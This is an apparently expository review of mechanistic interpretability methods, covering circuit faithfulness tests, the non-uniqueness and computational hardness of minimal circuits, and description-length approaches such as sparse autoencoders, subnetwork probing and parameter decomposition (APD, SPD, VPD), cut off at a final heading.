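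Causal scrubbing, the stricter test mentioned earlier, is more systematic. For the string-closing circuit, its two requirements would work like this:

- Each node outside the circuit takes a value from some other piece of training text, and the model should still close the string correctly.
- When two prompts both open with a double quote, swapping the value of the quote type classifier between them should leave the answer unchanged.

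The first requirement would prevent much of what went wrong in Drori's circuits. Nodes outside the circuit still take values of normal size, so the residual stream doesn't shrink and normalisation does little to amplify it. These values also change between trials, so a circuit can't depend on the other nodes having one convenient set of values.

A good circuit might also fail the test. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each vary by about 0.1 around their averages. If the test draws their values independently, their combined effect varies by about 3.2 (0.1 × √1,000). A circuit that supplies a signal of 3 would then give the wrong answer about one time in six. In the full model, the same nodes might vary together so that their effects cancel, and a signal of 3 would then be enough. Drori considers causal scrubbing a step in the right direction but possibly too strict.

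Gao and colleagues say their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", and they expect that full confidence will eventually require some form of it.

The commenter from the parameter decomposition work proposed deleting only some of the nodes outside the circuit. These can be chosen at random or by an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the deletions that raise the loss most. With two parts A and B outside the circuit, there are four possibilities: delete neither, only A, only B, or both. Ordinary pruning tests only the last. If A and B cancel, deleting only A leaves B's effect in place and raises the loss, so both parts have to go into the circuit. With 1,000 nodes outside the circuit, there are about 10³⁰¹ possibilities, too many to test them all, so the adversary has to search for the harmful ones.

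The commenter thinks this would also remove the need to freeze the normalisation. That seems plausible, because the adversary can leave most of the other nodes running, which keeps the residual stream at its usual size. But if the adversary could choose different deletions for each prompt, it might break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch. Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary of this kind when training their decomposition.

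### A stricter comparison in a vision model

Drori suggested finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) did something similar with DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the trained model's weights, then trained the rest further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang looked for the nodes needed to decide whether an image belongs to that class.

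The search resembled Gao and colleagues' method, including mean ablation, but Zhang took three precautions:

- The circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues and Drori scored circuits against the correct answers. A target based on the model's own outputs would have ruled out the nonsense task, because the model never gives those answers.
- Each normalisation step divided by at least as large a number as in the full model, so it could not amplify a weak signal.
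- Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to the same level of agreement with their models.

Zhang measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which discounts the matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a circuit agrees with its model on 85% of images and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. The average target κ in the main comparison was 0.69.

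The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,100. Circuits in the four sparse models in the main comparison were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. Some of this increase came from the extra training. In a separate comparison, a dense model that received the same training without losing any weights had circuits 0.24 points larger, and deleting 70% of the weights added another 0.58 points. When Zhang replaced ablated nodes with their values on other images, which is closer to causal scrubbing, one 70%-sparse model still had larger circuits than the dense model, but a 90%-sparse model showed no clear difference.

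Counting weights gives a very different impression, because the sparse models' circuits had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. But deleting 70% or 90% of all weights at random would leave any fixed set of nodes with 3.3 or 10 times fewer weights, so the circuits had shrunk no more than the network as a whole. Gao and colleagues' main measure also counts edges, so it could show a large improvement for the same reason.

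The precaution about normalisation also mattered, because without it the circuits of the dense and 70%-sparse models matched their models much less closely than the 90%-sparse models' circuits did. This made the sparsest models' circuits look smaller than they should.

Zhang also checked the circuits without relying on how well they fitted. In a model that had lost 70% of its weights and not been retrained, Zhang restored the deleted weights in one class's dense circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class, and far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. The circuits therefore included weights that the class depends on.

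These results don't settle the question for weight-sparse language models. Zhang deleted weights from a finished network, which had already learned to spread its computation over many nodes. Gao and colleagues impose sparsity during training, when the model can still learn a different structure, and well over 90% of the weights in their sparsest models are zero. Drori found fewer nodes in models trained this way, but used the pruning method that Drori calls flawed in the same post.

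## Why the smallest circuit is neither unique nor easy to find

Better tests of faithfulness would rule out many of the misleading circuits that Drori found, but circuit size would still be an uncertain measure. A network can contain several circuits that pass the same test equally well, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the smallest.

### Sixteen circuits for one output

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network that shows how this happens. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six nodes:

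| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ (1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0) |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The network combines all six nodes with XOR, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂. The output therefore always equals x₂.

Suppose a circuit is faithful if it gives the right output on all four possible inputs when the other nodes are deleted. Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 are faithful. One is v₁ alone. Another is v₂ with v₄, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Someone who saw only v₁ would say that the network copies its second input, while someone who saw only v₂ and v₄ would say that it mixes the two inputs and then removes the first. Both circuits give the right output on every possible input, so testing them on inputs can't settle which description is correct.

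Both readers would also make wrong predictions about the full network. Deleting v₁ makes the network output 0 on every input, which a reader who saw only the v₂ and v₄ circuit would have no reason to expect. Deleting v₂ also breaks the network, although v₂ isn't in the one-node circuit.

Trained networks have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts how a team led by Maxime Méloux trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR and checked every candidate explanation. When the team looked for a circuit and then interpreted it, they found that a network could have several circuits that made no errors, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms could match the same network's internal values. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the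 size of the network.

One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron's value might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats values above 0.25 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75.

Circuit size is still meaningful when ten circuits tie for the lowest edge count, because the minimum is a single number. But ties weaken the reason for caring about that number, which was that a person who reads a small circuit learns how the model does the task.

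### Repeated searches in language models

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They also reworded prompts and changed the settings. The circuits varied widely under nearly all of these changes.

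Some of this variation comes from differences between prompts and exists before the search begins. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, one prompt at a time, and found that it differed a lot between similar prompts. Faster approximate methods added further noise. Because each edge is either included in the circuit or left out, a small change in its score can change the circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their searches on resampled data and report how stable the circuits are.

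*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences matter. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. The researchers ran ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm described earlier, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used separate prompts for rare and common words and extracted 75 circuits in total.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For repeated runs on words of similar frequency, the average index was 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.39 share about 56% of their edges.

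Despite these differences, the circuits seemed to do the same thing. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band. Adding these to the edges common to all bands raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the edges' own band. The method did detect real differences in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, but it would miss differences inside a single attention head or MLP.

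The circuits also varied in size. In the largest model, circuits for the rarer words had 3.2% of the model's edges, over a quarter more than the 2.5% for the most common words. There was no reliable sign that the mechanism differed.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. Averaging over templates could therefore hide real differences, whereas the variation between repeated runs on one template is mostly noise. The paper also reports that a newer way of scoring edges gives circuits at least as stable as those from the usual method.

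One reply to non-uniqueness is that researchers should look for a stable algorithm rather than a stable set of components. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components that carried it out changed. If so, an explanation of the algorithm can be right even though the choice of edges is partly arbitrary. This is a weaker defense of circuit size as a measure, because circuit size counts those edges.

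### Minimal circuits with smaller ones inside

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect object circuit by the three criteria described earlier. The circuit should perform like the full model (faithfulness), still do so when both lose the same nodes (completeness), and contain only nodes that matter in at least some cases (minimality).

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* constructs a model for which these criteria fail. Node A does the task perfectly, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1. The model sums the three outputs, so the constants cancel, but deleting only one of the constant nodes makes the output wrong.

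| Circuit | Task score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three-node circuit and the one-node circuit inside it both meet all three criteria. The second row is also odd, because removing a node makes an incomplete circuit complete.

Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on what counts as a node. If a researcher draws the two constants as a single node, deleting that node changes nothing, so the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Testing the deletion of every group of nodes would fix the problem without redrawing the graph, but a circuit with 26 nodes has about 67 million groups.

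Hadad and colleagues' toy network separates four standards that people might mean by "minimal". The counts below follow from checking all 64 subsets.

| Standard | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Circuits that meet it | Their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its nodes breaks it | 16 | 1 to 6 nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | 8 | 1 to 5 nodes |
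| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | 5 | 1 or 2 nodes |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | 1 | 1 node |

Even the whole six-node network is quasi-minimal. The circuit made up of v₂ and v₄ is subset-minimal, since neither node works alone, but it is twice as large as the smallest circuit.

A greedy search starts with the whole network and deletes one node at a time, as long as the circuit stays faithful. It can delete v₆, but then deleting any other single node makes the circuit unfaithful, so the search stops at five nodes regardless of the order in which it tries them. To shrink the circuit further, it would have to delete a pair of nodes that cancel each other, such as v₂ and v₃, in one step.

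Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding nodes never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy test is not monotonic, because v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added. One way to make a test monotonic is to require the circuit to work whatever values the other nodes take, much as causal scrubbing does. If the deleted nodes in the toy network can each take a value from a different input, they no longer cancel. The only subset-minimal circuit is then v₁ to v₅, which is five times as large as v₁ alone.

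### A statistical test for unnecessary edges

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned minimality into a statistical test. For an edge e in a circuit C, they measure how much its removal changes the task score on an average example:

δ(e, C) = average of |score of C − score of C without e|

Noise alone will make this number greater than zero, so they need a baseline. They add a random path to the circuit, assume the path is useless, and measure the change when they remove one of its new edges. Repeating this many times shows how large a change to expect from a useless edge. If removing an original edge causes no larger change, they conclude that the edge is unnecessary. They use a stricter threshold when testing many edges, since some would otherwise fail by chance.

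Shi and colleagues applied this and other tests to six published circuits. The two built into a model by design behaved as expected. The four discovered in trained transformers did less well, though all were far from random. A circuit for completing function documentation passed the minimality test. For two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

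Passing the test is weak evidence of minimality, because an edge counts as necessary unless there is evidence that it isn't. The test also removes only one edge at a time, so the model with nodes A, −1 and +1 would pass.

### Why the search is hard

There are limits to what any algorithm for finding circuits can guarantee. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, which also form the MLP modules of transformers. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the full network on a single given input.

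Finding a circuit within a given size that matches the network on a limited set of inputs has been proved NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one without the running time growing explosively as networks get larger. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs seems to make the problem even harder, because checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out every input on which it might fail.

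Even approximating the smallest circuit is hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit that is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one that is arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Both limits hold even for shallow networks.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, is easy. If we delete the nodes one at a time in a fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails by the end, so some single deletion must break it. A binary search, which halves the range with each test, can find such a deletion among a million nodes in about 20 tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. That would also explain why its circuits can contain many nodes that do nothing.

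These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also note that researchers can translate the single-input version into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well. They leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

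A paper that reports a circuit with 144 edges has shown that 144 edges are enough to pass its test, but the smallest circuit that passes might have 140 edges or 20.

### Proving that a circuit can't be smaller

Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of nodes from which every working circuit must include at least one. These sets give a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Suppose every circuit fails if it leaves out node a, both b and c, or both d and e. A working circuit then needs a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of d and e, so it has at least three nodes. If a search has found a working circuit with five nodes, the smallest has between three and five.

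The method requires a monotonic test. In experiments on small image networks, no circuit was smaller than its lower bound. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit the same size as the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit could meet the test.

In the same study, a stricter test led to larger circuits. The researchers used a verifier, a program that can prove a claim about every input in a region, to require that circuits stay close to the full network under any small change to the input. Ordinary searches, which checked only sample inputs, produced circuits with this property in 10–47% of cases, depending on the dataset. With the verifier, all the circuits had it, but they were 2–26% larger on average. Each search also took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

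### Could the search explain a 16-fold gap?

An imperfect search could distort Gao and colleagues' 16-fold gap between dense and sparse circuits. If "overshoot" means the size found divided by the smallest possible size, then

measured gap = true gap × (dense overshoot / sparse overshoot)

The search could account for the whole gap only if it overestimated the size of the smallest circuit by a factor 16 times as large in the dense model as in the sparse one.

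Other studies give a rough idea of how much the search method affects circuit size. In the Pythia experiments, moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of 2 to 3, though faithfulness can change with it. The largest effect is in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which runs an existing search many times, deleting examples at random before each run, and keeps only the components found in nearly every run. On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with the same or better accuracy.

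Their method also comes with a guarantee. If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the decisions about the components it keeps will, with high confidence, survive any r changes to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

When p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. This guarantees that the circuit is stable, but not that it is faithful or the smallest possible. A search could exploit the same quirk of ablation in every run.

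An 80% reduction is a factor of five. If the dense circuits could shrink that much and the sparse ones were already the smallest possible, the 16-fold difference would fall to 3.2-fold. This suggests that part of the difference is real, but the comparison is rough because Anani and colleagues used a different model and a different search.

The error could also go the other way. Sparse models are larger than dense ones with the same loss, so a circuit search in them may have more nodes to choose from and may overshoot the smallest circuit size by more. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same number of tuning runs, but the overshoot may still differ between models.

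Their search minimises nodes, so even a perfect version of it might not find the circuit with the fewest edges. In a dense MLP, a circuit with one neuron and 12 channels has 13 nodes and 12 edges. A circuit with five neurons and five channels has only 10 nodes but 25 edges.

How researchers test a circuit can also distort its reported size. Some tests keep all of a node's outgoing edges active if the circuit includes at least one of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Researchers who used this test but counted only the selected edges would report a circuit far smaller than the one they tested.

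Several experiments could show how much of the gap is due to the search. Researchers could run the search much longer on both models and see whether the dense circuits shrink more. They could use several search methods with many random starts and compare the smallest circuits that any method finds. They could also build a circuit of known size into a dense model and check whether the search recovers it.

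A lower bound on circuit size in the dense model would be the strongest evidence that its smallest circuit is larger than the sparse model's. Suppose a search finds a 9-edge circuit in the sparse model and a 144-edge circuit in the dense one. If someone proved that any circuit passing the same test in the dense model has at least 72 edges, the true gap would be at least eightfold. No lower bound is needed for the sparse model, because finding a smaller circuit there would only widen the gap. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so the first such proof would probably have to use a much smaller pair of networks.

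## Describing activations and parameters in as few bits as possible

Even a proof that no smaller circuit exists wouldn't show how much information each edge holds. In principle, a single weight could store a 3,000-character page of text as a number with 24,000 binary digits. Abudy and colleagues use this possibility to argue that researchers should measure networks in bits.

Real weights have limited precision, so the extreme case can't occur. At 16 bits each, the values of nine weights hold at most 144 bits. The argument is stronger against counts of larger units, because an attention head or learned feature contains hundreds or thousands of numbers that the count leaves out.

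Abudy and colleagues also tested whether scoring by bits produces better networks, using small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, and six artificial languages with exact rules. For each language, they started from a "golden" network that already gave every possible next symbol its true probability. A search algorithm then made random changes and kept the versions with the best scores. One score added the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. Another, called L1, replaced the bits for the network with a penalty on the absolute sizes of its weights, which tends to make a network sparse.

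| Language | Network | Bits for the network | Bits left unexplained in training | Excess error on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of matched brackets | Golden | 579 | 2,122 | 0% |
| | Scored by bits | 327 | 2,130 | 2.0% |
| | Scored with L1 | 1,629 | 2,010 | 16.1% |
| Fragment of English | Golden | 870 | 2,233 | 0% |
| | Scored by bits | 414 | 2,232 | 2.0% |
| | Scored with L1 | 1,215 | 2,209 | 12.6% |

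Although L1 favours sparse networks, it made both networks longer and worse at predicting new strings. Scoring by bits did much better, but it replaced a perfect bracket network with a slightly wrong one, because the change shortened the description of the network by 252 bits and lengthened that of the training data by only 9. The shortened English network assigned zero probability to a symbol that can occur. With limited data, the network with the shortest total description can therefore be one that only approximates the rule.

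A score that counts the bits needed to write weights as fractions is hard to use on large models. A tiny change to a weight can turn a simple fraction into a complicated one, so the bit count can change abruptly and gradient descent can't minimise it. Methods for language models therefore need smoother substitutes.

### Counting the bits in a set of switches

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) made an early attempt to count bits in a language model. They wanted to improve probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations to see whether they encode some property, such as each word's part of speech. A very simple classifier may miss information that is there, but a more powerful one may learn the task by itself, in which case its success is weak evidence about the model.

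Their alternative, subnetwork probing, trains on-off switches that remove weights from BERT, an early Google language model, to find a subnetwork that does the task. A simple classification layer turns the subnetwork's output into labels. They measured the probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to send its settings, at one bit per switch. For a conventional probe with one hidden layer, they allowed between 1 and 32 bits per trained parameter.

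BERT's layers contain the equivalent of 72 matrices with 768 rows and 768 columns. Cao and colleagues varied how many weights share a switch:

| One switch for each | Bits |
|---|---|
| Matrix | 72 |
| Neuron | 55,296 |
| Weight | 42.5 million |

Accuracy was high even with 72 bits, both for tagging parts of speech and for working out which word depends on which. The conventional probe became much less accurate at around 20,000 bits.

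The 72 bits can specify a sub-network with tens of millions of weights, but only to someone who already has BERT. They also leave out the classification layer, which has about 13,000 trained weights if there are 17 parts of speech. Each switch takes one bit whether it keeps a matrix or deletes it, so the total measures how much freedom the search had rather than how small the sub-network is. A search with 72 switches has far fewer sub-networks to choose from than one with thousands, so it has less opportunity to produce the nonsense circuits described earlier.

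As a check, Cao and colleagues reset all of BERT's weights to random values, after which a good probe should fail. On recognising names, their probe's score fell from 88 to 31, while the conventional probe's fell only from 85 to 53. On the other two tasks, the two probes' scores on the random model differed by at most about three points. The evidence that switches learn less by themselves therefore comes mainly from one task.

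*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies the method to a transformer to look for a sub-network that handles new combinations of familiar parts. The study trains the switches on the generalisation examples, so its result depends heavily on the assumption that switches can't learn much of the task.

### Sending activations to a friend

Researchers usually prefer the sparse autoencoder with the fewest active features for a given accuracy. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the one with the shortest description instead, and call the result an MDL-SAE. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the dictionary of features. For each token, the message has to say which features are active and how strongly:

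bits per token ≤ k × (B + log₂ D)

Here k is the number of active features, D is the number of features in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength. For one layer of GPT-2 small, with B = 7, the formula gives:

| Method | Active features | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 numbers | None | 5,376 |
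| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The correction doesn't change the main conclusion. The dictionary in the last row is as sparse as possible, with one active feature per token, yet its messages are longer than the ordinary autoencoder's because identifying the active feature takes so many bits. The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat, since it loses 7% of the variance in the activations and the other two methods lose none.

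The table also leaves out the dictionary, which the friend needs only once. It has 768 numbers for each of 25,000 features, so at 8 bits per number it takes about 154 million bits. Using the dictionary instead of sending raw activations saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would never save as many bits as it takes to send.

If the friend had a copy of GPT-2, the message could be much shorter. We could send only the text, which takes less than 16 bits per token, and the friend could run the model on it to reproduce every activation. But the friend would learn nothing about what the activations mean, so a short message isn't enough for interpretability. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several active features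 should just be their separate explanations combined.

### Why the sparsest dictionary isn't the shortest description

Reducing the number of active features usually requires a larger dictionary. In the GPT-2 example, going from 65 active features to 60 shortens the message only if the new dictionary has fewer than about 87,000 features. Someone who minimises only the number of active features would accept a dictionary of any size.

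The same pressure causes feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Suppose A and B are features that are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or it can have three entries, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second dictionary always has fewer active features on average, since an input with both A and B activates one entry instead of two. The number of bits depends on how often A and B occur together:

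| Share of inputs with both | Entries in dictionary | Average active features | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B are unrelated) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% (A and B usually go together) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | 3 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

These figures use the average length of the best code for each entry and treat a feature as either present or absent. The split gives fewer active features in both cases, but it uses fewer bits only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate entry for "both".

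Minimising description length can also favour a hierarchy of features. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Encoding "bird" and "other animal" separately takes 1.62 bits per input. Encoding whether there is an animal, and then whether it's a bird only if there is one, takes 1.5 bits. The average number of active features rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so a method that rewards sparsity would reject the shorter description.

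Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea by training autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. The autoencoders varied in dictionary size and number of active features but had the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description length had intermediate sparsity, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Features in sparser autoencoders resembled whole digits, while those in denser ones resembled small fragments.

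The strokes are intuitive, but the researchers judged them by eye, on a simple dataset where people already know what the parts should look like. They suggest that description length could reduce the need for expensive human ratings, but they collected none to check whether the two agree. Their procedure also requires training many autoencoders and choosing among them, because description length isn't part of the training objective.

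### Splitting the weights into components

Activations are the results of a model's computations, and a short description of them may leave out how the model produced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed describing the weights instead. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the list of a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component is a list of the same length, so it can include weights from many neurons and layers. For example, a single component might hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, even if that knowledge is scattered across the network.

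The components have three aims:

- They should be faithful, which here means that they add up to the original weights. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns what the model computes.
- They should be minimal, so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each component should be simple.

For simplicity, Braun and colleagues use the rank of a matrix. A rank-one matrix looks for one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output, with a strength that depends on how well the input matches. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices and no fewer. If there are C components in total, the description length for one input is the sum over the active components of

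log₂ C + α × (total rank of the component)

The first term encodes which component is active. The second uses α bits per rank to encode how much the component contributes to the output.

This formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one component. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, a separate piece takes 18 bits whenever it is active, and a merged component of rank two takes 26 bits, even if an input uses only one of its pieces. Merging therefore saves 10 bits on each input that uses both pieces and adds 8 bits on each input that uses only one. It shortens the total description when the share of inputs using both pieces, among those that use either, exceeds α/(log₂ C + α), which is 44% here. Raising α to 20 moves this threshold to 67%, so the number of components depends partly on the α that researchers choose.

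Components can add up to the original weights without being meaningful. Suppose someone trains 99 specialist networks that have nothing to do with the original, then defines a 100th component as the original weights minus the other 99. These sum exactly to the original weights, and for any input, one specialist can reproduce the original output, but the components reveal nothing about how the original network works. Braun and colleagues rule this out by requiring that removing any combination of the unused components, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output. In the example, removing only some of them would leave a jumble of weights that ruins the output.

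APD couldn't check all these combinations, so it estimated each component's influence from gradients, kept the k most influential, and trained them to reproduce the output. It also replaced rank with a smoother penalty.

The researchers tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses 40 inputs into 10 dimensions and then reconstructs them, and APD found a component for each input. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function, although some components also included part of a second one.

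APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only after extensive tuning, especially of k. For a real model, nobody would know the right value of k in advance.

### Removing parts at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory. Researchers can group these into larger components afterwards.

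SPD also replaces the choice of k with a trained estimate, g, of how necessary each subcomponent is for each input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the network must still give its original output. A subcomponent with g = 0.2 therefore keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength, while one with g = 1 is left intact. Training also pushes g towards zero, so g should stay high only where the network uses the subcomponent.

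In the toy network with 40 inputs, the components were now within about 1% of the right size. The researchers also added a layer that copies its two-dimensional input unchanged. SPD used only two of the 20 available subcomponents for this layer, the fewest possible, whereas a sparse dictionary could keep splitting it into ever narrower features.

SPD also changed how the researchers interpret the network that computes 100 functions. APD had divided the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on nearly every input, which suggests a single component of rank 50. The researchers think APD's result came from a poor choice of k.

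If APD's 100 components each had rank one in that matrix, APD's formula would give about 15 bits for an input that needs one function. For a rank-50 component, it gives about 400 bits. The description that researchers now consider correct is therefore much longer than the one they rejected. SPD also has a sensitive setting. If it pushes too strongly towards small g, the matrix splits into about 100 parts again. But the decomposition then reproduces the network's outputs poorly, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong.

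### Removing the worst combination of parts

Random removal was too weak a test for language models. If many unneeded subcomponents each have a small effect, the effects mostly cancel out when subcomponents are removed at random, but removing a carefully chosen combination can push the output far in one direction. In decompositions trained only with random removal, Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations whose removal made the predictions worse than random guessing.

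Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains against an adversary like the one described earlier. The adversary sets how much of each unneeded subcomponent to remove, carries these amounts over from one batch of text to the next, and improves them in three small steps on each batch. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates of g to preserve the output despite these removals. It also still uses random removal, so that the method doesn't focus only on worst cases.

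VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that are needed on many tokens. A rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, such as one when its input matches a pattern and another when the input is the opposite of that pattern. Splitting the matrix in two doesn't reduce the number of active subcomponents per token, so the earlier method didn't encourage it. The new penalty does, because it grows roughly as f × log₂ f, where f is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is needed. A subcomponent needed on 10,000 tokens has a penalty of about 133,000. Splitting it into two that are each needed on 5,000 tokens lowers the total to about 123,000.

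This penalty can be justified in terms of bits. Rounding the weights of a frequently used subcomponent causes errors on more tokens, so its weights need more precision, and the number of extra bits grows with log₂ f. But the researchers chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments, and they aren't confident it's the best choice.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. The final decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, were needed at each token position.

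Specifying which 205 of 10,000 subcomponents are needed takes about 1,440 bits. Writing out the subcomponents themselves takes far more, because each one has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers. That makes 15 to 38 million numbers in total, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. The decomposition therefore shortens the description for each input, but it doesn't make the network as a whole much shorter to write down and may make it longer.

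That saving reduces accuracy. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text, and using only the needed subcomponents raises it to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails the strict requirement that one can remove unneeded parts in any combination. An adversary could move the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of searching, and by 40.2 with 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary with enough freedom can exploit random noise, but they expect that a better decomposition could be more robust than this one.

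When all four MLPs were replaced at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held whether the count was of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or total active weights. But VPD had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to copy each layer's activations. With matching objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared. It still performed more evenly across objectives than the transcoders, which did well mainly on the one they were trained for.

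A clearer advantage is that VPD doesn't keep splitting its parts. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above) when the number available increased eightfold. The transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. VPD's count is therefore more informative, because it depends less on the chosen dictionary size.

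To rate interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several pieces of text that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. They scored this well only when the researchers ignored cases where g was below 0.1, which the researchers defend on the grounds that those cases barely affect the model's loss. No people took part, and the test shows only that a subcomponent responds to similar pieces of text, not that a person could say what it computes.

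### Closing a bracket with 14 parts or 158

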